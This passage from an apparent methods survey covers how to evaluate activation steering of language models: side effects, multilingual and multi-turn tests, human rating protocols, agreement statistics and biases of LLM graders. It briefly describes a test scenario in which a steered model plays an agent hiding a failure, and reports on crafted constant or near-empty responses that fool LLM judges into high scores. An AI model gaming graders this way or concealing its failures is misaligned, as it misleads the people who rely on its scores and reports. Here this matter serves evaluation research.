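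This result doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the side effects. They recalculated the average with a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99% of them, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they put most of the weight on a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that suits them better than prompting.

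The average is a poor guide to coherence. Fluency is only one of the eleven measures, so if a method destroyed it and left everything else alone, the average would worsen by only one eleventh. Five of the measures use the model's probabilities for ready-made answers, so the model doesn't write any text for them. Gibberish might even improve the jailbreak measure, as it could in the test that Stickland and colleagues used. The separate curves for relevance and fluency are a better guide to coherence.

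The choice of layer may also have disadvantaged some methods. The researchers applied most methods at layer 20 in both models. On the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had found that the difference-of-means vector scored 0.30 at layer 10 but 0.18 at layer 20. On the 9B model, layer 20 was the better of the two layers they tried, so the comparison is fairer there.

SteerScope also includes a test on prompts unlike those used to build the vectors. The researchers took each method at a fixed strength and gave the smaller model the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured every change against the unsteered model in the same language, so that the model's weaker Korean, for example, would not count as steering damage. These are four of the 13 methods in the results, with changes in points out of 2:

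| Method | Concept gain, English → other languages | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

Relevance loss grew for 11 of the 13 methods and fluency loss for 9. The difference-of-means vector is the clearest example of why checking only whether the concept carried over is not enough. It expressed the concept as well as it did in English but did more than twice as much damage.

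The two methods whose relevance loss shrank, FLAS and a single-layer version of A-PSR, also expressed the concept less in the other languages, which is probably why they did less harm. The 13 methods include both prompted baselines, both kinds of retraining, and nine methods that change activations. Relevance loss grew for seven of those nine, and so did fluency loss. The comparison leaves out methods that gained little in English, and it covers only the smaller model.

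### Conversations of several turns

Nearly all of these tests stop after one answer. In a conversation, the steered model's earlier replies become part of its input, so a small fault can grow. For example, if the first reply relies on a stock phrase, the model may repeat that phrase more often in later replies.

Herbster and colleagues tested this by having an unsteered copy of the model play the user. In 20 honesty scenarios, the steered model played an agent hiding a failure, such as publishing a secret access key, and the user asked about another aspect of the failure in each of five turns. In 40 compassion conversations, a distressed user looked for support over ten turns.

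The study compared three kinds of steering. One adds the same vector to every token's activations. The other two change a token's activations only when they fall on the wrong side of a learned threshold. One of these moves the activations to a set target, and the other reflects them across the threshold. In the single-turn honesty test, all three scored between 87 and 89 for coherence.

The grader's coherence scores also differed little between methods over five turns of the honesty test, staying close to those of the honest unsteered model. The methods differed more in repetition, which the researchers measured by counting sentences that closely matched one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that had appeared before. The fixed vector caused the most repetition, while the reflecting method produced about as much as the honest unsteered model.

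In the longer compassion conversations, the grader's coherence scores also fell over the ten turns with the fixed vector but held steady with the other two methods. With the fixed vector, the share of repeated four-word sequences within single replies rose from about 4% to 18% by turn nine.

Repetition across turns rises even without steering, because each new reply has more earlier text to match. The steered model should therefore be compared with the unsteered model at the same turn, not with itself at turn one. The grader also needs to see the earlier turns. A grader that sees only the latest reply can't detect that the model has given the same comforting paragraph four times, or that the reply contradicts one from two turns ago.

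## Human ratings and how well graders match them

Most of the coherence scores in the previous section came from language models. Evaluators usually check such scores by having people rate some of the same texts, but people also disagree about steered text. An evaluator therefore has to measure how closely people agree with each other before judging how closely a grader agrees with them.

### Reading before scoring

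Before scoring begins, the evaluator should read about 30 raw outputs from across the range of steering strengths, including some unsteered ones, because a rubric only covers failures that its author thought of. Izawa and colleagues, for example, noticed the capitalised words and missing line breaks while rating answers by hand, and none of their metrics measured either.

For some concepts, a person reading the output may not be able to tell successful steering from damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a human study that left out punctuation concepts because an answer full of commas could be a success or a breakdown. The researchers also left out code and mathematics, which many raters would struggle to read.

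### What raters should see

That study has one of the more careful protocols for rating steered text. The researchers generated 300 answers by combining ten concepts, six everyday requests per concept and five methods. They excluded four answers on which the grader failed, leaving 296. Raters saw the same text as the grader, including answers that stopped mid-sentence at the 128-token limit.

On the first screen, raters judged the quality of the English without seeing the request or the concept. Their instructions were to ignore formatting and abrupt endings, and included the warning that "Text can be completely off topic and still be perfectly well written." Asking about fluency first keeps one judgment from influencing another, as separate requests to a grader do. It also gives raters the same information as the grader, so differences in what they saw can't explain a disagreement.

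Raters shouldn't know which method or steering strength produced a text. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, gave trained annotators three anonymous answers to each of 50 prompts, in shuffled order, one of them unsteered. Blinding works less well at high strengths, because raters who have read a few answers that keep returning to "carrot" can guess which ones came from a steered model. Mixing several methods still makes it harder to guess which method produced each answer.

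The order in which raters see answers can also affect their ratings. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that an exceptionally good text may sway the ratings that follow it. A bad one could do the same, so a clumsy answer might look quite good after three that loop. Giving each rater a different random order keeps this effect from always falling on the same answers. Showing each rater a few answers twice, far apart, helps measure how consistent their ratings are.

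Raters hired online need more guidance and more checks. For *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a study of ordinary generated text, crowd workers first read a description of each criterion and several examples of texts that met or failed it. The researchers threw out responses that failed an attention check. A paragraph with its words shuffled would make a good check in a coherence study, because a rater who was paying attention wouldn't call it fluent.

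### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. It can be high even when the ratings contain no information. Suppose two raters use only two marks, and each gives the top mark to a random 95% of texts without reading them. They both give the top mark 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both give the low mark 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so their raw agreement is 90.5%.

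Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their own proportions of marks but assigned them at random. In the example both values are 0.905, so κ = 0. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

Now suppose two raters read 100 answers. Both call 30 of them broken and 50 of them fine, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater calling ten of those broken. Raw agreement is 80%. Each rater calls 40% of the answers broken, so p_e = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 and κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58. These ratings are far more useful than the careless ones, despite the lower raw agreement.

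On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a disagreement between 0 and 2 is worse than one between 1 and 2. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between the two scores for the same text, and D_e is the average distance expected by chance. The linear version uses the distance itself, and the quadratic version uses its square.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it works for any number of raters and doesn't require every rater to score every text. It computes D_e from all possible pairs of ratings, whichever texts they belong to. For example, suppose two raters give four texts the scores (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The squared distances are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so D_o = 0.25. The 28 possible pairs among the eight ratings have an average squared distance of 1.39, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/1.39 = 0.82.

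Many papers report a correlation instead, but a grader that always scored ten points higher than people would have a perfect correlation with them.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every text deserves the same mark. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a case in which two annotators agreed almost perfectly but had a kappa of about 0, because one label applied to almost the whole sample. In such a sample, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. The low value doesn't prove that the raters were careless, because the sample had too little variety to test them. This will often happen with weak steering, where most answers are fluent. A published table of how often each pair of marks occurred lets readers see which problem applies.

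### How reliable people are

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) tested whether untrained people could tell human writing from text by GPT-3, a model released in 2020. The raters couldn't do it in any of three domains, and they based their decisions mostly on surface qualities of the text. The researchers then tried three kinds of training. Training with examples led raters to pay more attention to content but didn't significantly improve their accuracy across all domains.

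Guessing who wrote a text is a different task from judging its coherence. But a rater who judges coherence by surface features will probably miss the failures that are hardest to detect in steered text, such as a grammatical answer that contradicts itself.

More experienced raters may help. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, cites researchers who needed experts to distinguish human writing from model output of the time, including Karpinska and colleagues (2021), who used English teachers. The survey also reports that crowd workers find it very hard to judge whether a text is free of redundancy. A loop of "like, like, like" is easy to spot, but noticing that an answer gives the same advice three times in different words may take a trained reader.

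A confident tone can also influence raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgments of errors. People also preferred the more assertive outputs, and they gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency when scoring their overall preference.

This matters for steering because many vectors change how confident a model sounds. A "passionate" answer might get a higher coherence rating than a "loser" answer with equally sound reasoning. None of these three studies used steered text, and the models they tested are several generations old. But the findings are about human habits, which have probably changed less than the models.

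Recent work on steered text also shows limited agreement between annotators. *Steering Without Breaking* tested steering on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Two annotators rated 100 outputs, balanced across four models and the five fluency scores that the grader had assigned. They gave the same fluency score 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24, so no grader could agree closely with both of them.

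### Macocco and colleagues' 1,200 texts

The largest item-by-item comparison of a grader with people on steered text comes from Macocco and colleagues. They drew 1,200 texts at random from all their models, methods and concepts, and divided them among themselves. Each author scored texts from 0 to 2 using the grader's own instructions, without knowing where the texts came from. The results cover 1,188 of the texts:

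| Quality | Same score | One apart | Two apart | Raw agreement | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept expression | 992 | 141 | 55 | 83.5% | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 84.5% | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 817 | 326 | 45 | 68.8% | 0.46 |

Fluency has slightly higher raw agreement than concept expression but a much lower kappa. The human and grader scores differ by an average of 0.17 points for fluency and 0.21 for concept expression. The kappas imply that the differences expected by chance are about 0.44 and 0.96. The fluency scores must have varied much less, probably because most of the texts were fluent, which made chance agreement more likely and lowered the kappa.

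Most of the disagreement on relevance comes from 176 cases in which the human rater gave a 1 and the grader gave a 2. Many of these texts expanded on the instruction without carrying it out. For example, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", the model defined the word "belief". The grader rated this as relevant, while the human raters expected an explanation of a particular belief.

Macocco and colleagues argue that relevance agreement is close to that of the other two qualities after accounting for this mismatch. If all 176 cases counted as agreements, raw agreement would rise to 83.6%, but that figure is too high because most, not all, of the cases fit the pattern. Counting them this way also doesn't make the grader's relevance scores more accurate. The grading prompt printed in the paper reserves a score of 1 for text that merely specifies the instruction further, so the grader seems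 not to have followed part of its rubric. It gave 72% of all texts the top mark for relevance, which makes it hard to distinguish good methods from one another on this quality.

The authors also scored a shared set of 30 texts to measure their agreement with each other. Their average kappa was 0.82, well above the grader's agreement with them on fluency and relevance. But this is an average over all the measures, so their agreement on one of them could be weaker. People who have worked on a rubric together also tend to apply it more consistently than strangers would. Garces Arias and colleagues, who also rated their own study's texts, acknowledge that experts may interpret quality differently from ordinary users.

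Apart from the shared set, each text apparently had one human rater, so a rater's moment of inattention counts as an error by the grader and lowers the kappas. Macocco and colleagues had the grader give its score before its explanation because this agreed better with human ratings than the reverse order. If they used the same ratings to choose the order and to calculate the final kappas, the kappas are slightly too high.

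### Izawa and colleagues' pairs

Izawa and colleagues showed three annotators, none of them native English speakers, two answers side by side and asked which was more coherent. The annotators judged 60 pairs, ten for each persona. In a separate set of 60 pairs, they chose the answer that expressed the persona more strongly. They picked the same answer as the grader in 91.7% of the coherence judgments and 92.8% of the persona judgments. Random choices would agree half the time, so 91.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83.

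The design prevents coherence and persona expression from being mistaken for each other. In the coherence test, both answers expressed the persona strongly, with scores between 80 and 100. In the persona test, both answers were coherent.

However, the coherence pairs were easy to tell apart, because one answer always scored above 80 for coherence and the other between 10 and 30. The test shows that people can see a gap of at least 50 points in the grader's scores. It doesn't show whether they can see the difference between 60 and 75, which is often the size of the gap between two steering methods or two neighbouring strengths.

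The annotators may also have relied on surface features of the text, such as capitals. They agreed with the grader in all 90 coherence judgments for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, but in 75 of 90 for the other three, whose low-scoring answers less often had capitals and missing line breaks. With only ten pairs per persona, this difference may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if capitals made the choice easier.

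### Smaller checks and what their numbers mean

Several other steering papers include a human check. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites one from AxBench, in which five people each scored 30 steered texts. *MetaSteer* (2026) compares a grader with one postgraduate student who speaks English as a second language. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) covers emotional steering and has by far the most raters. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steers a model that plays the user in test conversations and has people rate the style of its requests.

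| Study | What people rated | Human ratings | Agreement with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Concept, relevance and fluency | 5 people, 30 texts each | Pearson correlation 0.58 |
| *MetaSteer* | Steered outputs | 1 person, 50 texts | Intraclass correlation about 0.70 |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | Fluency | 2 people and a tie-break, 100 texts | 73% raw agreement |
| *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors* | Text quality | 190 people, over 7,000 ratings including emotion | Mean correlation 0.78, range 0.16 to 0.99 |
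| *Investigating Assistant Bias* | Brevity, informality and pacing | 30 people, 6 per text, 200 texts | Spearman correlation 0.80 |

The last column can't be read as a ranking, because the studies used different statistics and combined the human ratings in different ways. In AxBench, the correlation among the human raters was 0.57, about the same as the grader's correlation with them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites this result to support using the same kind of grader. The result is fair evidence that the grader is about as good as one more human rater, but one person's scores are evidently quite noisy.

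A simple model can estimate how much noise in the human ratings lowers the grader's measured correlation. Suppose each person's score is a judgment shared by all raters plus some independent noise. If two people's scores correlate at 0.57, each person's scores correlate with the shared judgment at √0.57 ≈ 0.75. The grader's correlation with the shared judgment is then 0.58 / 0.75 ≈ 0.77. With the same grader, averaging five people's scores for each text would have raised the measured correlation from 0.58 to about 0.72.

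*Investigating Assistant Bias* averages six people's ratings for each text, which partly explains its high correlation. The study also mixes texts from four steering strengths, and large differences between strengths are easy for both people and graders to see. The correlation was only 0.44 for informality, where people also agreed least with each other, so the grader had less of a consensus to match.

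The same study shows that a correlation can hide differences in average score and in the size of the steering effect. Between no steering and the highest strength, the average human score rose from 2.23 to 3.77, while the grader's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The grader gave lower scores on average and overstated the effect of steering by about a seventh. *MetaSteer* also uses a type of intraclass correlation that ignores a constant difference between raters.

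For style vectors, the mean correlation between the grader's scores and human ratings is a respectable 0.78, but some conditions fall far below it. In the lowest, the correlation is 0.16, so the grader's scores barely predicted what people thought of the text.

*Steering Without Breaking* has the most useful breakdown of grader-human agreement for choosing a steering strength. The grader was fairly reliable at the extremes of the fluency scale, where it matched the human consensus at least 78% of the time. At the middle score of 3, it matched only 55% of the time. An evaluator looking for the strongest setting that still produces acceptable text will work mostly with answers in this middle range.

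### Scoring the same texts again

A grader may give the same output different scores when it repeats the grading. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the fluency of the same 250 outputs three times, on a scale from 0 to 2. The scores matched 87.6% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. They ran the grader at temperature 0, so this setting evidently doesn't guarantee identical scores.

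This check measures whether a grader scores consistently, so a grader that wrongly gave every repetition loop full marks would still pass. The result is useful because inconsistency limits how closely a grader can match human ratings, since scores that change between runs can't all match a fixed set of human scores.

All 250 outputs came from one setting, in which the researchers switched off a single feature of Gemma-2-2B. Fluency in that model stayed close to normal. The same paper's experiments on GPT-2 damaged fluency far more at high strengths, and scores for such borderline text might be less consistent.

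Izawa and colleagues reduced this kind of variation by using the grader's probabilities instead of a single sampled score. They took the 20 most likely next tokens, kept the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and averaged them, weighted by probability. If a grader gives 40 and 60 equal probability, its score is always 50, whereas sampling would give 40 on some runs and 60 on others. The method reduces random variation but not systematic error.

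### How to validate a grader

About 200 answers are enough for a useful check. If a grader and a person agree on 80% of answers, and chance agreement is 50%, then kappa is 0.6. Its approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) / (1 − 0.5)

for n answers. This gives ±0.22 with 50 answers and ±0.11 with 200. With 50 answers, the evaluator couldn't distinguish a mediocre grader from a good one.

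Which answers are rated matters as much as how many. If 5% of a method's outputs are broken, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten broken answers, too few to show whether the grader can detect them. A better sample would have 80 answers from the steering strength the evaluator expects to use and 30 from each of four others: no steering, weak steering, a strength slightly above the expected one, and one at which the text clearly breaks down. Each answer should come from a different prompt if possible, and the sample should include every method being compared.

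Some of the grader's labels, which record whether a concept is present, may still be rare. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a sampling method that addresses this. The researchers drew one random example per concept, then added more examples of each label the grader had assigned. One annotator checked the labels and agreed with 94% of them.

An evaluator who samples answers by the grader's own scores needs to reweight the results to match the full experiment. Suppose the evaluator checks 100 answers that the grader passed and 100 that it failed, and people find 10 broken answers in the first group and 80 in the second. The grader caught 80 of the 90 broken answers in this sample, or 89%. But if it passes 90% of all answers in the full experiment, then out of every 1,000 answers it passes 900, of which 90 are broken, and fails 100, of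 which 80 are broken. It catches only 80 of the 170 broken answers, or 47%.

With the sample ready, the check can proceed as follows:

1. Let the raters practise on 20 or 30 other answers, discuss their disagreements and clarify the rubric. Leave these answers out of the results.
2. Have three people rate each of the 200 answers independently, under the blind conditions described above. Warn them if the steering might produce offensive text.
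3. Calculate alpha among the people. If it is low for one quality, fix that part of the rubric before blaming the grader.
4. Calculate the grader's weighted kappa with each person, and compare it with the kappas between pairs of people. The grader is about as reliable as another rater if the values are similar.
5. Repeat the comparison for each strength and each method. Pooling all the strengths can produce a high kappa just because everyone recognises gibberish.
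6. Read the answers on which the grader and most of the people disagree, as Macocco and colleagues did when they found the pattern behind the 176 cases.

Human ratings are affordable. In *Investigating Assistant Bias*, each participant received £5.40 for a 20-minute study in which they rated 40 short requests on three scales. At that rate, 600 ratings, each covering all three scales, would cost £81 before the platform's fees. Full-length answers would cost more because they take longer to read.

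A grader can match human ratings well enough for some purposes but not others. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared a grader with trained raters on interpretations of interviews written by unsteered models. The grader's scores followed the broad differences between models, but their values differed substantially from the human scores. Han, Shin and colleagues recommend using such graders to rule out weak models, not to replace human judgment. Someone evaluating steering with a similar grader could use it to discard bad settings, then have people compare the few that remain.

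If the evaluator rewrites the grading prompt after reading where the grader and the human raters disagree, the new prompt needs to be tested on fresh answers, so it is worth setting aside about a third of the human ratings at the start. The evaluator can also reuse the ratings to check the grader whenever its model changes, since a new version may score the same text differently.

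## Systematic errors of LLM graders

A grader can match human ratings on most answers and still put two steering methods in the wrong order. This happens when its mistakes fall more heavily on one method than on the other. The average score of a method m is roughly

score = q_m + c + b_m + noise

Here q_m is the true coherence of the method's answers, c is an error that affects every method equally, and b_m is an error specific to that method. When an evaluator subtracts one method's score from another's, c cancels out. Grading more answers reduces noise but not b_m. Suppose method A is truly 4 points more coherent than method B, but the grader takes 6 points more off A for a reason unrelated to coherence. B then leads by 2 points, and grading more answers makes this wrong result look more certain.

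The common error c still matters to anyone who applies a fixed cut-off or compares scores across papers. A bias can belong to c in one comparison and to b_m in another, depending on how much the methods' outputs differ.

### Criteria that bleed into one another

Graders often let one quality affect the mark for another. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, damaged 1,000 short texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a single quality. GPT-3.5 then scored the texts before and after the damage. The numbers below are the average drops in score, in points:

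| Change to the text | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| A person or thing swapped for another | 1.97 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 2.91 |
| Redundant wording | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

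Changing "tablet" to "smartphone" leaves a sentence grammatical, yet such swaps lowered grammar scores by about two points. Reordering the sentences should lower coherence scores, but it barely did. GPT-4 was better at detecting damage relevant to the criterion, but it also penalized irrelevant damage more. Telling the grader to consider only the stated criterion improved grading only slightly and inconsistently.

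These graders are old, and the texts they graded were summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. But steered answers often contain something out of place, such as a bridge in a recycling guide, so the same bias could lower their fluency scores.

LLM graders may penalize some concepts regardless of how coherent the text is. Robertson and colleagues prompted an unsteered model to keep bringing up a given concept. Its answers averaged 91.0 out of 100 for coherence when the concept was Google and 78.8 when it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in coherence, because Google fits into more conversations than a bridge does, but any remainder would be a penalty for the concept itself.

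If a grader lowers coherence scores for expressing the steered concept, the penalty roughly cancels out when all the methods express the concept equally strongly. Otherwise it favours the method that expresses the concept least. Suppose the grader subtracts 0.2 points from coherence for every point of concept expression, and two methods both deserve a coherence score of 80. The method with a concept score of 90 gets 62, and the one with a concept score of 40 gets 72.

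More recent experiments show that the other criteria in the prompt add to the problem. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a grader's verdicts on criteria judged in separate requests with its verdicts on the same criteria judged together. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of individual criteria, but all its verdicts matched on only 36% of the conversations. Random variation can't explain this, since graders' verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when the same request was repeated. On a dataset with only three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, the same model's scores still matched only 70% of the time.

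*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 LLM graders on student essays and measured how strongly their scores for different qualities moved together beyond what the essays' real quality explained. Grading each quality in a separate request halved this effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was larger in LLM graders than in trained human raters, so human ratings of steered text may need the same precaution.

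Asking about each quality in a separate request doesn't completely solve the problem. Hu and colleagues did this and still found that graders confused the qualities. AxBench hides the question from the fluency grader, which removes one source of confusion, but the grader may still score a sentence about a bridge lower because it is odd.

### Scores bunched at the top

Han and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts. Claude gave the full mark for coherence to 59 of the 60 interpretations that they selected for human rating. In its explanations, Claude typically called a response "logically cohesive" if it contained no contradiction or obvious error of reasoning, so the score worked as a yes/no check.

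The grader missed differences that people saw. Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped mid-sentence, and the human raters gave it 4.06 out of 5 for coherence, the lowest average of the five models. On the same scale, the grader gave it 4.88 and each of the other four models at least 4.99. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) describes a similar case in lesson design, where every system scored near the maximum on several criteria even though expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness.

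Bunching usually shrinks the gaps between methods, but it can also reverse their order. Suppose a grader gives 100 to any answer that deserves 90 or more. Method A slightly damages every answer, so each deserves 92. Method B leaves 95% of its answers perfect and turns the other 5% into gibberish that deserves 20, so its true average is 96. The grader gives A an average of 100 and B an average of 96. Such a grader favours methods that do a little damage everywhere over methods that occasionally fail badly.

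A stricter prompt may only move the bunching of scores to the other end of the scale. Liu and colleagues told their grader to be "strict" and to keep 10 for flawless writing. Human web text, packed into blocks of 512 tokens, averaged 3.96 out of 10, and three small experimental models averaged between 0.5 and 0.9. The packing may have made the human text look worse than it was. Still, the three models' averages are so close together that it is hard to tell the models apart.

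An evaluator can check whether scores are bunched by counting how many answers receive the highest and lowest possible marks. If most answers from the competing methods share one mark, pairwise comparison is a better choice, provided the grader is not allowed to call every pair a tie.

### Constant and empty answers

A lenient grader can also give high marks to text that doesn't answer the prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same irrelevant response to every prompt. Their best response had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The best verified results from real models at the time were 57.5% and 8.96.

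The successful responses were carefully constructed to confuse the grader, while responses that simply claimed to be excellent won less than 1% of the time. A steered model is unlikely to produce such a carefully constructed response by accident, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary coherence scores. But it shows that a grader can give a high mark to text that doesn't answer any question.

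Near-empty answers are a more realistic danger, because a steered model may stop after a word or two. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that graders accepted responses with almost no content as correct solutions to reasoning problems. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on LLM graders, reports false acceptance rates as high as 80–90% for some inputs, across models including GPT-4o and Claude 4. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used a grader to train another model on mathematics. In one run, 200 of the 216 wrong answers that the grader accepted were completely empty.

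All three works concern graders that check whether a solution is correct. A coherence grader has a different task and may not accept empty text at the same rate. But its rubric may not cover empty answers, and a grader that looks for faults will find no grammatical errors, repetition or contradictions in them. If it therefore rates empty answers as coherent, it favours steering methods that produce more of them.

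Training can make a grader more robust. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, it cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42, and the remaining mistakes involved coherent text with wrong mathematics. For a coherence test, it is less work than training to give empty answers the lowest mark without using the grader, and to report how many there were. Comparing a method's answers with each other also helps, because a collapsed model may give almost the same fluent paragraph for every question, and a grader that sees one answer at a time can't detect this.

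Detailed rubrics may not help much here. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics, reports that detailed rubrics make graders more accurate on standard samples but less accurate on adversarial ones. A list of things to check may lead the grader to ignore everything else.

### Length, position and familiar style

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists known biases of LLM graders, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position and the grader's own writing. Each bias can change the ranking of steering methods, but only under some test designs.

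Length bias is a problem when steering makes answers longer or shorter. In the compassion test of Herbster and colleagues, strong steering with a fixed vector lengthened the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. If a grader added a hypothetical one point per 100 extra tokens, that method would gain more than 6 points. Hu and colleagues found that adding unsupported material to the end of a text lowered its fluency score by 0.03 points and left its coherence score unchanged, which suggests that padding at least does little to lower scores.

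Adjusting scores for length after grading can overcorrect. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its win rates because longer answers tend to win. Zheng and colleagues tested a short response that was the same for every prompt, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%. A safer approach is to grade some answers twice, once as written and once with a redundant closing paragraph. If the padded versions score higher, the difference shows the size of the bias, and the evaluator can restrict comparisons between methods to answers of similar length.

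When a grader compares two answers, position bias leads it to favor one because of the order in which they appear. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* cites evidence from 12 graders and over 100,000 judgments that this bias is stable and differs from model to model, so it isn't just random variation. If a grader picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, an evaluator who always puts the steered answer first would see it win 60% of comparisons, a lead of 70 Elo points.

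*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) randomises the order of the answers, which turns position bias into noise. Running every comparison in both orders also removes the bias from the average, and shows how often the verdict depends on order alone. If the verdict changes with the order in 30% of pairs, the grader can't distinguish the answers in those pairs, and the evaluator should count them as ties.

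Graders' preference for their own style is harder to remove. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much graders raise the scores of their own outputs after allowing for quality. The bias was positive for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families. The bias was small, roughly equal to a 0.02-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the gap between two good systems may be no larger.

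LLM graders may favour outputs from their own model family partly because they find those outputs more predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies that link self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. To test how much of the preference this explains, the study records the probability that each grader assigns to each response.

A grader's bias toward its own model family may not cancel out when an evaluator compares several ways of steering a single model. Answers from a prompted or weakly steered model probably read more like the family's usual writing than strongly steered answers do, so the grader could favour prompting over steering even when the two are equally coherent. An evaluator can test this by grading a sample with a model from another family and checking whether the prompted model's lead shrinks. Rewriting all the answers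 in one neutral style would be unfair, since the style is often the trait that the steering was meant to produce.

The grader also shouldn't see who or what wrote an answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that a grader's ratings shifted when labels attributed a text to the grader itself or to another model. Coherence was one of the four qualities rated. A label such as "steered, α = 8" in the grading prompt could also shift the ratings.

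### Whether another grader gives the same order

Two graders can give very different marks to the same text. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and the most lenient grader differed by 219 points on essays scored from 0 to 1,000. Correlation with human scores did not reveal this gap because it ignores how high or low a grader's scores are overall. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 graders.

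Updating a grader can also change the overall level of its scores. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested did this, by up to 133 points, and four also changed how well the scores agreed with human scores. Sunkavalli then adjusted each version's scores using essays that humans had scored. This reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1, but the graders still disagreed about individual essays.

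The most direct check for steered text comes from Robertson and colleagues, who had three models grade the same 88,000 responses. The responses covered 20 concepts, with 40 settings per concept (39 combinations of layer and strength, plus prompting). The average concept score was 59.2 with Gemma 3 12B, 47.7 with GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 with Nova 2 Lite. A reader who compared concept scores from different graders could therefore mistake a gap of up to 19 points between graders for a difference between methods.

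The order of the settings depended less on the grader, but it did change:

| Pair of graders | Concept, Pearson | Coherence, Pearson | Coherence, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and Nova 2 Lite | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Nova 2 Lite and Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The Pearson correlation of 0.97 means the graders agree on which settings make the text incoherent. The Spearman correlations, which use only rank order, are lower because many settings score between 90 and 100, where small differences decide the ranking. The high Pearson correlations are therefore weak evidence that the graders would agree on the best of several good settings.

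The best setting often depended on the grader. For each concept, Robertson and colleagues multiplied each grader's concept and coherence scores and looked for the setting with the highest product. That setting was the same for all three graders on 9 of the 20 concepts, the same for two of them on 7, and different for each grader on 4. The highest products correlated at 0.90 or more between graders, so the graders largely agreed on how well each concept could be steered. The competing settings may have been nearly equally good, in which case the choice between them hardly matters.

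This check compared settings of one steering technique, so it doesn't show whether the graders would rank different techniques in the same order. Outputs from different techniques may differ in length and style as well as strength.

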